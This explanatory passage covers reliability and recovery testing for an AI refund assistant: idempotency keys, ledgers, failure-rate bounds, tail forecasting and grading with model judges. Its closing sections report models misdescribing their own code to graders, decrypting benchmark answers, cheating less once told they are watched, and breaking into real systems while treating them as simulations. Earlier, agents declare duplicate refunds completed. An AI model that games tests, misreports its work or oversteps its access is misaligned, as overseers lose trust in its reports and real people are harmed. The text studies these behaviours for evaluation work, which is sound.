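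| Point of interruption | Has the provider paid? | Refund in the shop's records? | If the assistant simply repeats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Before the request leaves the shop** | No | No | One refund, as intended |
| **2. While the request is on its way** | Not yet, and perhaps never | No | One refund or two |
| **3. After the payment, before the reply arrives** | Yes | No | Two refunds |
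| **4. After the reply arrives, before the tool records it** | Yes | No | Two refunds |
| **5. After the record, before the e-mail** | Yes | Yes | Two refunds, unless the tool checks the record first |

The order record is the same at the first four points, so a reader could not use it to tell them apart. Testers who interrupted the refund only at point 1 would conclude that retrying is safe.

### Keys, ledgers, reconciliation and compensation

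An action is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying $60 is not. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, recommends building services so that any number of identical calls has the effect of one. Payment providers usually do this with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the shop attaches to each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the first result and pays nothing more. Clearpay's *Idempotent requests* uses a failed refund request as its example and says these keys are especially important for partial refunds. A provider can easily refuse to refund a whole order twice, but two $60 refunds on a $500 order could both be genuine.

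The shop should therefore create one key per claim. If two identical lamps from the same order arrive cracked, a key made from the order number and the amount would block the second refund. Creating a new key for every attempt would give no protection against duplicate refunds. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old and then treats a repeat as a new request, so a retry after a two-day outage could pay twice even if the shop reuses the correct key. Clearpay protects refunds for longer.

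An *action ledger* is a lasting record in which the tool writes each action before attempting it and the outcome afterward. After a crash at point 3, the ledger contains an entry such as "claim 318, $60, started" with no outcome. The shop can't tell from this entry whether the customer has the money, but it can tell which claim to investigate and which key to use.

*Reconciliation* means checking the target system to find out what happened. The shop looks for claim 318 in the provider's accounts. If the payment is there, the tool completes the shop's records. If not, it sends the request again with the same key. At point 2, however, the payment may be missing because the request has not arrived yet.

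*Compensation* is a second action that makes up for the first. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it for long database operations. The database splits the operation into smaller steps and, if it can't finish them all, runs further steps to amend what it has already done. For a double refund, the shop could ask the customer to return $60. This works only if the shop knows what happened. Otherwise, it could ask a customer who was never paid to return money. A customer who was paid twice may also have spent the extra money.

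Once a customer has read an e-mail, the shop can only send a correction, so the assistant should not confirm a refund until the ledger shows that it is complete. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, observes that payments and messages often cannot literally be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined provide any way to roll back changes.

### Removing the safeguards one at a time

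In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested keys, a ledger and reconciliation together. Xu built a *runtime*, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, and a small target system where calls could add an alert, update a ticket or change the status of a case. The target kept its own list of what had happened, which served as the oracle.

Xu injected ten classes of fault:

- invalid permission for an action;
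- a crash after the runtime had reserved an action in its ledger;
- a crash just before the action took effect;
- a lost or delayed reply;
- a crash after the action but before the ledger entry was complete;
- a failure to save the evidence of an action;
- a failure to complete the ledger entry;
- a pause or forced stop;
- a repeated request;
- tampering with the saved evidence.

There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, of which 4,000 on each were fault-free. Xu compared the full design with three simpler ones, which had no ledger of actions and no protection against repeats, and with versions of the full design that lacked one part. The main counts were the same on both platforms:

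| Design | Trials with repeated effects | Outcomes still ambiguous after a crash that followed the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Full design** | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| **Full design without reconciliation** | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| **Each simpler design** | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |

These counts leave out trials in which Xu could not confirm that a reply had been lost or delayed. In a later experiment that did confirm this, the simpler designs repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials and the full design in none. Those 66 were all the trials that involved alerts or tickets. In the other 34, which involved changes of status, the target rejected the repeat because it accepted a change only if the case still had its previous status. The 117 in the table therefore depends partly on Xu's mix of actions. A refund would have similar protection if the provider paid only claims that its own accounts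 listed as unpaid.

In fault-free trials, the full design completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest design (3.0 versus 20.6 on Windows and 42 versus 319 on Linux). The slower speed would hardly matter to a shop with 100,000 chats a year (about one every five minutes), but it could matter to a large payment company.

The safeguards also introduced a new failure mode, because the runtime would not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The shop should decide in advance whether staff may close a refund whose log is incomplete.

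### Why preventing duplicates is not recovery

A recovery test that counts only duplicate actions can miss other failures, since a refund tool that never issued a refund would pass it. Xu's version without reconciliation repeated no actions, but after each of the 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened. When Xu instead removed the ledger and related functions, there were again no duplicates, but all 170 actions in one comparison had taken effect without a final entry in the runtime's records, and successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

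Stripe's guide seems to disagree. It says a client can fully resolve an ambiguous failure by repeating an idempotent request until it succeeds. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves a version of this claim. If a service acts at most once on each key and returns the original result for repeats, then resending the request with the same key until a reply arrives produces exactly one effect.

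The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Xu's 100 ambiguous outcomes partly reflect a design choice. The runtime had suitable keys, but it reported an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. Resending the requests might have resolved many of these outcomes. Idempotency makes a retry safe, but recovery also requires a ledger and a process that acts on it. The key has to survive the crash and still be valid, and a program or person has to notice the unfinished claim and resend the request. The refund must also still be due, since the customer's bank may have returned the money in the meantime.

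Xu's results come from one author's runtime and a target built to honour that runtime's keys. The 200 trials reused 24 constructed cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 independent incidents would be. The matching counts on Windows and Linux show that one program behaves consistently on two machines. Xu also recorded all 96 model responses before the fault trials, so the model received no information about the faults and did not determine what happened after them.

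### When the model decides whether to retry

Li tested nine live models on tasks that used simulated services such as billing and e-mail. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, and the agent could look up the result, the six strongest models almost always did so before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, but Li had told the models to do everything exactly once, which made them more careful.

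When the original request was still in transit, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. They checked for the action, found no sign of it and sent the request again, and both requests then took effect. Better judgement cannot fully solve this, because a lost request and a delayed one look identical until the delayed one arrives. Any rule that eventually resends a lost request will also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

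Waiting helps only if the shop knows the longest possible delay. Li tried delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, and even a program that waited an hour before checking left duplicates in 16% of runs. Keys worked better, and the duplicate rate for four models across all the faults fell from 28% to 4% once every action that needed a key accepted one. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates in that test arose when the agent sent no key the first time or made up a new one for the retry. The refund tool's code should therefore create and store the key, so the model can't change it.

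In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate refund, the agent reported the task as completed, so testers who relied on its closing message would miss most duplicate refunds.

Testers would also miss some harm if they looked only for duplicates. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent's own code had failed partway through, without any injected fault. They estimate that about one in four recoveries left harm behind. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in their main sample, 20 duplicated something, and the other ten deleted users' data or took a wrong new action, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the sample came from a few agent configurations, many with older models, so this estimate may not apply to current agents. But the refund assistant could make the same kinds of mistake, for example by cancelling an order to start again.

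### A test with pass criteria

Software engineers called this goal *recoverability* long before language models. ISO/IEC standard 25010 (2023), a general model of software quality, includes it. The software-quality website arc42 gives the definition as a product's capability to recover the data directly affected by an interruption or failure and re-establish the system's desired state.

This definition suits the refund well, because the desired state includes exactly one payment. The usual measurements are less suitable. ISO/IEC's (2026) draft of the companion standard 25023 measures recoverability by average recovery time and the share of data that is backed up. An assistant that was working again after three seconds but had paid $120 would score well on both.

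An older standard for recovery tests, number 25045 from ISO/IEC (2010), is more helpful. Testers first run the system normally, then disturb it, and finally check that its data are consistent. For the refund assistant, the procedure could be:

1. Complete a $60 refund without a fault on a test copy of the shop's systems. Save the provider's accounts, the order record, the ledger and all e-mails.
2. Reset everything and interrupt the same refund at one point in the timeline. Over the whole series, cover every point, and include a request that arrives after the retry and a retry after the key has expired.
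3. Restart whatever stopped and let the system recover. Note when the fault began, when the system detected it, when recovery started and when it ended.
4. If the system has not recovered by a set time, give the case to a member of staff who has not seen the test plan.
5. Wait until every delayed request has arrived, then compare all the records with those from the first run.

The refund assistant passes if it meets all five criteria:

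| Criterion | What testers check for the refund |
|---|---|
| **Nothing lost** | The customer has the $60, and the claim and the rest of the order record are intact |
| **Nothing doubled** | The provider's accounts contain one payment, and the customer received one confirmation |
| **Uncertainty reported** | Until the outcome was known, the assistant told the customer and staff that it was unknown |
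| **A person can finish** | Staff could find the claim, its key and the last known step, and complete the refund without paying again |
| **Measured time to restoration** | The money, the records and the message to the customer agreed again within a limit set before the test |

A double payment should still fail the second criterion if the shop later recovers the money. Li counts such cases as duplicates because the customer's account was wrong for a time and the correction might not have worked.

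For the fourth criterion, the 2010 standard lets testers simulate a human operator by waiting a fixed time and then running a prepared repair. This makes timings easier to compare, but it can't show whether the ledger is readable or whether staff have access to the provider's accounts.

The time limit should cover detection as well as repair. In a separate set of recovery trials, Xu's runtime recovered in all 138 applicable cases, with a median time of about one second on Windows and 0.3 seconds on Linux, but those times exclude detection because they start when recovery begins. If the refund shop notices a lost reply only in its monthly comparison with the provider's accounts, the customer may wait 30 days for the repair to start, and the key may have expired by then.

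## How many tests are needed and what a clean result shows

Suppose the shop picks 300 of last month's chats at random, runs them through a new version of the refund assistant and finds no wrong payments. The new version may still make some. A mistake that affects one chat in 500 has a 55% chance of not appearing in 300 tests.

### The rule of three

If each chat independently has a probability p of a wrong payment, the chance that n chats all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, 300 chats all go well only about 5% of the time, and at higher failure rates a clean result is rarer still. Testers therefore treat 1% as the highest rate that fits the result. For any number of tests, they find this upper bound by setting the chance of a clean result to 5%:

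(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows at 10,000 requests a day |
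|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1% | 100 |
| **3,000** | 0.1% | 10 |
| **30,000** | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests at most 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than 1%. The tests alone don't establish a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the shop knew beforehand.

If one of the 300 tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. After repairing the fault, the developers need 300 new chats with no failures to bring the bound back to 1%. Rerunning the same tests is not enough, because the developers have changed the assistant until it passed them.

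Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, an airline would need three billion hours without such an error to show that it meets the target, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

### Ten runs of 30 tasks

Because a model's output varies, testers often run each task several times. Running 30 tasks ten times each does not give 300 independent tests. Suppose an assistant always fails on 5% of customer requests and never fails on the rest. The chance that 30 randomly chosen tasks include none of the requests that cause failures is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, and repeating the tasks does not change it. With 300 different randomly chosen tasks, the chance would be about one in five million.

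In this extreme case, the 300 runs count as 30 tests and the bound is about 10%, not 1%. If the result of each run were pure chance, unrelated to the task, they would count as 300. For cases in between, survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the number of independent tests that a set of repeated tests is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how strongly runs of the same task agree, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 tests, and the bound is between 5% and 6%. A shop that wants to know its failure rate should therefore spend its budget on different chats. Repeated runs answer another question, which is whether the assistant treats the same request the same way each time.

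Different tasks can also share a cause of failure. If one employee writes all 300 test messages, they may all be in good English and mention the order number. If a language model writes them from five templates, the 300 messages may be worth little more than five tests.

### Which practices can give a failure rate

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate in the population the testers sampled from, so it applies to expected use only if the tests were a random sample of that use.

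| Tests | What 300 clean results support |
|---|---|
| **Random sample of real chats** | Wrong payments in fewer than about 1% of similar chats |
| **Edge cases from a list or a search** | The assistant handled these cases, with no rate for ordinary use |
| **Attacks** | This attacker did not succeed with this budget |
| **Refunds with an injected fault** | Wrong payments after fewer than about 1% of faults of this type |

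Failure-mode analysis is not in the table because it involves no test runs, so it cannot produce a measured rate.

Successful attacks and searches, including AutoElicit's, prove only that a failure is possible. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming deliberately shifts the tests towards prompts that cause failures. This reveals where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail.

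A recovery test measures a conditional rate, which is how often the assistant fails once a fault has occurred. The shop can turn this into an overall rate if it knows how common the fault is. Suppose testers interrupt 100 refunds and see no double payment. The assistant might still pay twice after up to 3% of interruptions, so if 1,000 refunds time out in a year, there could be up to 30 double refunds. If the shop handles 100,000 chats a year, it would need 10,000 clean tests of ordinary chats to reach the same bound. The smaller test can replace these only if the injected interruptions fall at the same points as real ones, in roughly the same proportions.

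The shop can treat edge cases similarly if it draws them at random from real claims. If 2% of claims involve two items and 300 of these pass, wrong payments affect at most about 1% of two-item claims, or 0.02% of all claims. But *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose ten equally common types of claim each pass 30 tests. Each type has a bound of 10%, so the average of the bounds is also 10%, although the 300 tests taken together support a bound of 1%.

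Rabanser and colleagues doubt that a single failure rate makes sense for agents in general. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. This requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stable conditions. An agent that browses the web has none of these. The refund assistant comes closer, since the shop can define a wrong payment and sample its chats, but the mix of claims in January, when customers return Christmas presents, may differ from the mix in June.

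### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried this kind of sampling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared the resulting rates with those in real use after the new model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

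For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. An existing test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, was correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is good evidence that a test designed to provoke failures is a poor guide to how common they will be.

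The replay method also has limits. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were more accurate where rates had changed substantially. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked.

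According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulating deployment cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming as well.

The shop could replay last month's chats before each model update, but it would have to restore every order record to its state at the time of the chat. Otherwise the assistant would see that it had already paid the refund. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools that its coding agents use. When this model could consult the original files and earlier tool responses, the simulated runs became almost impossible to tell from real ones.

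### A long tail of rare failures

Even with a correct failure rate, the shop can't tell from the rate how much its repairs will help. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary self-driving cars. Both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Both complete a billion miles of testing, and engineers then fix every problem they have seen.

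| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of kinds** | 100 | 100,000 |
| **Frequency of each kind** | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| **Surprises during testing** | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| **Kinds seen during testing** | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| **Distance between surprises after repairs** | Almost unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

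The two cars have identical test records, but the same effort makes one almost perfectly safe and leaves the other practically unchanged. The right-hand column shows what statisticians call a *heavy tail*, in which each rare event hardly matters by itself, but together they make up most of the risk because there are so many.

The refund assistant could have the same problem. Suppose it fails in one chat in 1,000. Then 100,000 test chats will contain about 100 failures. If the failures have ten equally common causes, testers will see each cause about ten times. If there are 10,000 equally common causes, nearly all the failures they see will have different causes, and fixing those causes will prevent about 1% of future failures.

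Testers can tell these situations apart by counting repeats. The share of failures whose cause has appeared only once is a rough estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, of the share of future failures that will have a previously unseen cause. If 90 of the 100 failures have causes that appeared only once, the shop should expect about 90% of its failure rate to remain after the repairs.

This calculation depends on what counts as one cause. There may be thousands of causes if each awkward wording of a late claim needs its own correction in the assistant's instructions. But if the shop puts the 30-day limit in the refund tool's code, one repair covers every wording, including those that testers never tried. Koopman's figure of 1.01 million miles likewise depends on each repair fixing only one kind of surprise. General safeguards are therefore worth much more than individual corrections when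 the tail is heavy.

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that self-driving car companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. Retraining a car on a problem may not fix it. Robotaxi companies therefore rely on remote staff to help with unfamiliar situations, but this works only if the car recognises that it needs help. Relying on the refund assistant's human approver has the same weakness, because the assistant will not pass on an unusual claim that it mistakes for an ordinary one.

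### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test can provide useful information about rare failures even if every result is correct. Suppose two customer messages both lead to correct refunds, but one would cause a wrong payment in 3% of repeated runs and the other in none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this percentage a query's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more queries.

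They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, theory and experiments suggest that, for the highest scores, ln S(ψ) is often close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On the extended line, one query in n scores above −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose one message in 100 to the refund assistant has an elicitation probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 3.2%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 4.6 to 3.5. If the trend follows a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time the number of messages grows tenfold. One message in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of at least 7.5%, and one in 100,000 at least 14%. The shop could make this forecast from 1,000 messages, but it would have to run many of them hundreds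 of times to measure such small probabilities.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by a language model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

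A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a rough warning may be enough to delay a release. The larger problem is that the method requires test and real queries to come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not study attackers who adapt. The forecast would fail once a successful trick became widely known, as with the "chargebak" misspelling.

### Later tests of the forecast

Results since then have been mixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk from the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. This was an easy test, since the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one. The queries also consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so a random split would have put paraphrases of nearly every question in both sets.

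In a harder case, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

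Their analysis helps to explain the difference from the original results. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. But the forecast can be far too low if a dangerous kind of query is so rare that the test contains none, because the line is then fitted only to the safer kinds. Jones and colleagues generated their queries on each topic from a single set of instructions, whereas real users write in many different ways, so such gaps are more likely with real prompts. The shop's forecast would have the same flaw if no customer in its sample had sent a forged notice.

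Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. In an experiment where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the average squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. But they warn that a model can learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

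*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measures small probabilities directly and offers more precise estimates for single queries, which could improve the data behind a forecast. Eshra and colleagues start with randomly generated prompts, keep those with the worst results, create variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. Keeping the worst tenth three times reaches the worst thousandth without testing thousands of prompts. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they say their probabilities do not predict how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

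### Reliability beyond the success rate

Two assistants with the same failure rate can differ in ways that matter to the shop. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure agents with twelve metrics in four groups. They used these metrics to evaluate 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on the 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark.

| Group | What the metrics measure | Results |
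|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Whether five runs of a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes varied for every model, and agents chose similar steps but in different orders |
| **Robustness** | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy | Most models scored near the maximum for faults and formats, but many did worse after rewording |
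| **Predictability** | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Newer models were less overconfident, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed |
| **Safety** | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the breach was | The newest models broke far fewer rules |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, although accuracy rose steadily. Progress was moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

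The formula for consistent outcomes comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure. If a task succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

An assistant that approves the same refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04. If it succeeds equally often on every task, its success rate is 60%. An assistant that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same success rate but scores 1, and the shop could learn which claims to send to staff. Five runs are too few for a precise score. An agent whose results were as random as coin tosses should score 0, but would average 0.2 with five runs per task because some tasks would come out the same way by luck.

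The high scores for tool faults should also be treated with caution. The researchers' software started a fault in 20% of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. A fault therefore persists 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so an error reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. A refund that takes four calls would have about an 8% chance of including an error. This is a much milder test than the targeted faults that led other agents to fabricate answers.

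The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon", which an average can hide. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of these three measures but causes the worst category of harm in one task out of 100. Their safety formula, 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity), gives it 0.99. Including this figure would raise its overall score from 0.8 to about 0.85. They recommend treating safety as a requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

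Their customer-service tasks are too few to verify such a requirement. For an agent that broke no rules in five runs of each of the 26 tasks, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 2% if all 130 runs were independent, and about 11% if runs of the same task always had the same result. At a shop with 100,000 chats a year, those bounds would allow about 2,000 to 11,000 violations a year.

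## Grading the results and keeping the tests realistic and contained

These calculations assume that testers grade every run correctly. If they overlook a wrong payment, 300 apparently clean chats may contain a failure. If they mark correct refunds as wrong, the shop may spend weeks repairing an assistant that works. The results can also mislead if the assistant behaves differently in tests than in real use, and a badly isolated test can itself cause damage.

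### Four ways to grade a run

| | What it can settle for a refund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Check on stored state** | Whether the provider's accounts contain exactly one payment of the right amount | It ignores how the assistant got there |
| **Code check on the log** | Whether the assistant established the customer's identity before it paid | It can misjudge cases that the programmer did not foresee |
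| **Human judge** | Whether the e-mail was clear and promised nothing that the shop won't do | People are slow, get tired and disagree |
| **Model judge** | The same questions as a human judge, for thousands of chats | Its errors are hard to predict and may resemble those of the assistant |

The shop should use the first two wherever they are sufficient, though code can also be wrong. In Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, the code that recalculated totals rejected some correct answers because it was based on a misreading of the task.

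A model's false explanation can mislead people. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code, but its account sounded so honest that the grader at first seemed to be wrong. Human judges of the refund assistant should therefore read the log of tool calls as well as the assistant's messages.

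Model judges don't get tired, and a shop can keep using them to monitor the assistant after launch. A contributor from the consultancy PwC lists these advantages in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, but warns that a judge's reasoning is hard to audit and its results depend heavily on its instructions. A judge might also be biased if it comes from the same model family as the system under test, although PwC had not seen this in its own work. PwC, which has developed such tools, still recommends that experts check a sample of the verdicts. Another contributor advises teams to collect a reason with every verdict, because the reasons can help them improve the judge's instructions.

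A model judge does particularly badly when it lacks the facts. The early, model-only version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor raised 118 objections, of which 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones.

### Correcting a judge's errors

Suppose the assistant makes a promise that the shop won't keep in 1% of chats. A model judge catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good chats. It reports a failure rate of

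0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585, or 5.85%.

In 10,000 chats, the judge flags 90 real failures and 495 good chats, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. The false flags also make progress hard to see. If the developers halve the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 5.85% to about 5.4%.

If r is the share of chats that the judge flags, s the share of failures that it catches and f the share of good chats that it wrongly flags, then r = ps + (1 − p)f, where p is the true failure rate. Solving for p gives

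p = (r − f) / (s − f) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01.

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The shop can estimate s and f by having people label a random sample of chats and comparing their labels with the judge's.

This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. A random sample of 500 chats would contain only about five failures, too few to estimate s. The estimate of f would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate. If the shop estimated f at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate would be about 2.2%, and at 6% it would be negative.

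When failures are rare, it is better to sample the flagged and unflagged chats separately. Suppose people read 200 of the 585 flagged chats and find 31 real failures, which suggests about 91 failures among all the flagged chats. They also read 500 of the 9,415 unflagged chats and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged chats, or 56, could still be failures. After reading 700 of the 10,000 chats, they can estimate that the true rate is probably between about 0.9% and 1.5%, with some extra uncertainty from the first sample.

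The people who label the chats should not see the judge's verdicts, since they might defer to them. The shop also needs new labels whenever the judge's model or instructions change. Adversarial tests need separate labels, because a judge that is rarely wrong about ordinary chats may be wrong more often when the messages come from an attacker.

### When two judges agree

Testers sometimes check a judge by having a second one grade the same runs, but the share of runs on which the two agree can be misleading. If each judge flags ten of 1,000 chats, but they never flag the same one, they agree on 980 chats, or 98%, even though they disagree about every chat that either one flagged.

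*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the example, pₑ = 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, so kappa is about −0.01.

Kaynar and colleagues had two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade 216 runs from RetryRealistic, their test of agents with faulty tools. When the models sorted the runs into categories of behaviour, such as retry loops, drifting from the task and fabrication, their labels matched on 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). When they compared each final answer with the known correct answer and labelled it "correct", "fabricated" or "honest failure", their labels matched on 94% (kappa 0.91).

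The known answers may not explain all of this improvement, because judges are also less likely to disagree over three broad labels than over a detailed list of behaviours. Both judges came from Anthropic, so they could agree because they made the same mistake, and one of them, Haiku, was also one of the four agents under test. Still, the result supports asking judges questions that have a definite answer, such as "Does the e-mail mention a refund that is missing from the provider's accounts?" rather than "Was the assistant careless?"

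### Models that recognise a test

Even perfect grading does not show how an assistant behaves in ordinary use if it behaves differently in tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised this.

A model that recognises a test may be able to look up the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some runs of a test that involves finding obscure information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The refund shop could cause a similar problem by leaving a field called "expected result" in its test orders.

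Newer models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's overview of its own tests reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The overview gives no figure, but Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internal state. An investigator with tools for reading that state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Anthropic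 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The 43% is based on a judge's scores, so it would need the same kind of correction as the shop's 5.85%. cheema's main objection is that the card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### How awareness changes behaviour

A small experiment by peralice measured the effect directly. In a test that tempted models to cheat, peralice added one line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line probably caused the drop, since nothing else in the instructions changed. But this was a few days' work on a single test environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

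A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic recreated one of these situations in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had reasoned that the situation was at least partly fake.

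This does not prove that the belief caused the harm. When Anthropic replayed part of Mythos 5's original incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its belief that the systems were simulated may have been partly an excuse. The percentages are also probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the program that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour.

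A hint that someone is grading the assistant's conduct could therefore hide failures, and a hint that the money isn't real could produce failures that real customers would never see. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling agents the purpose of a test mattered more than telling them they were being tested. There is strong evidence that leading models often recognise tests, since developers report it about their own products, but the evidence on how much this changes the models' behaviour is still weak.

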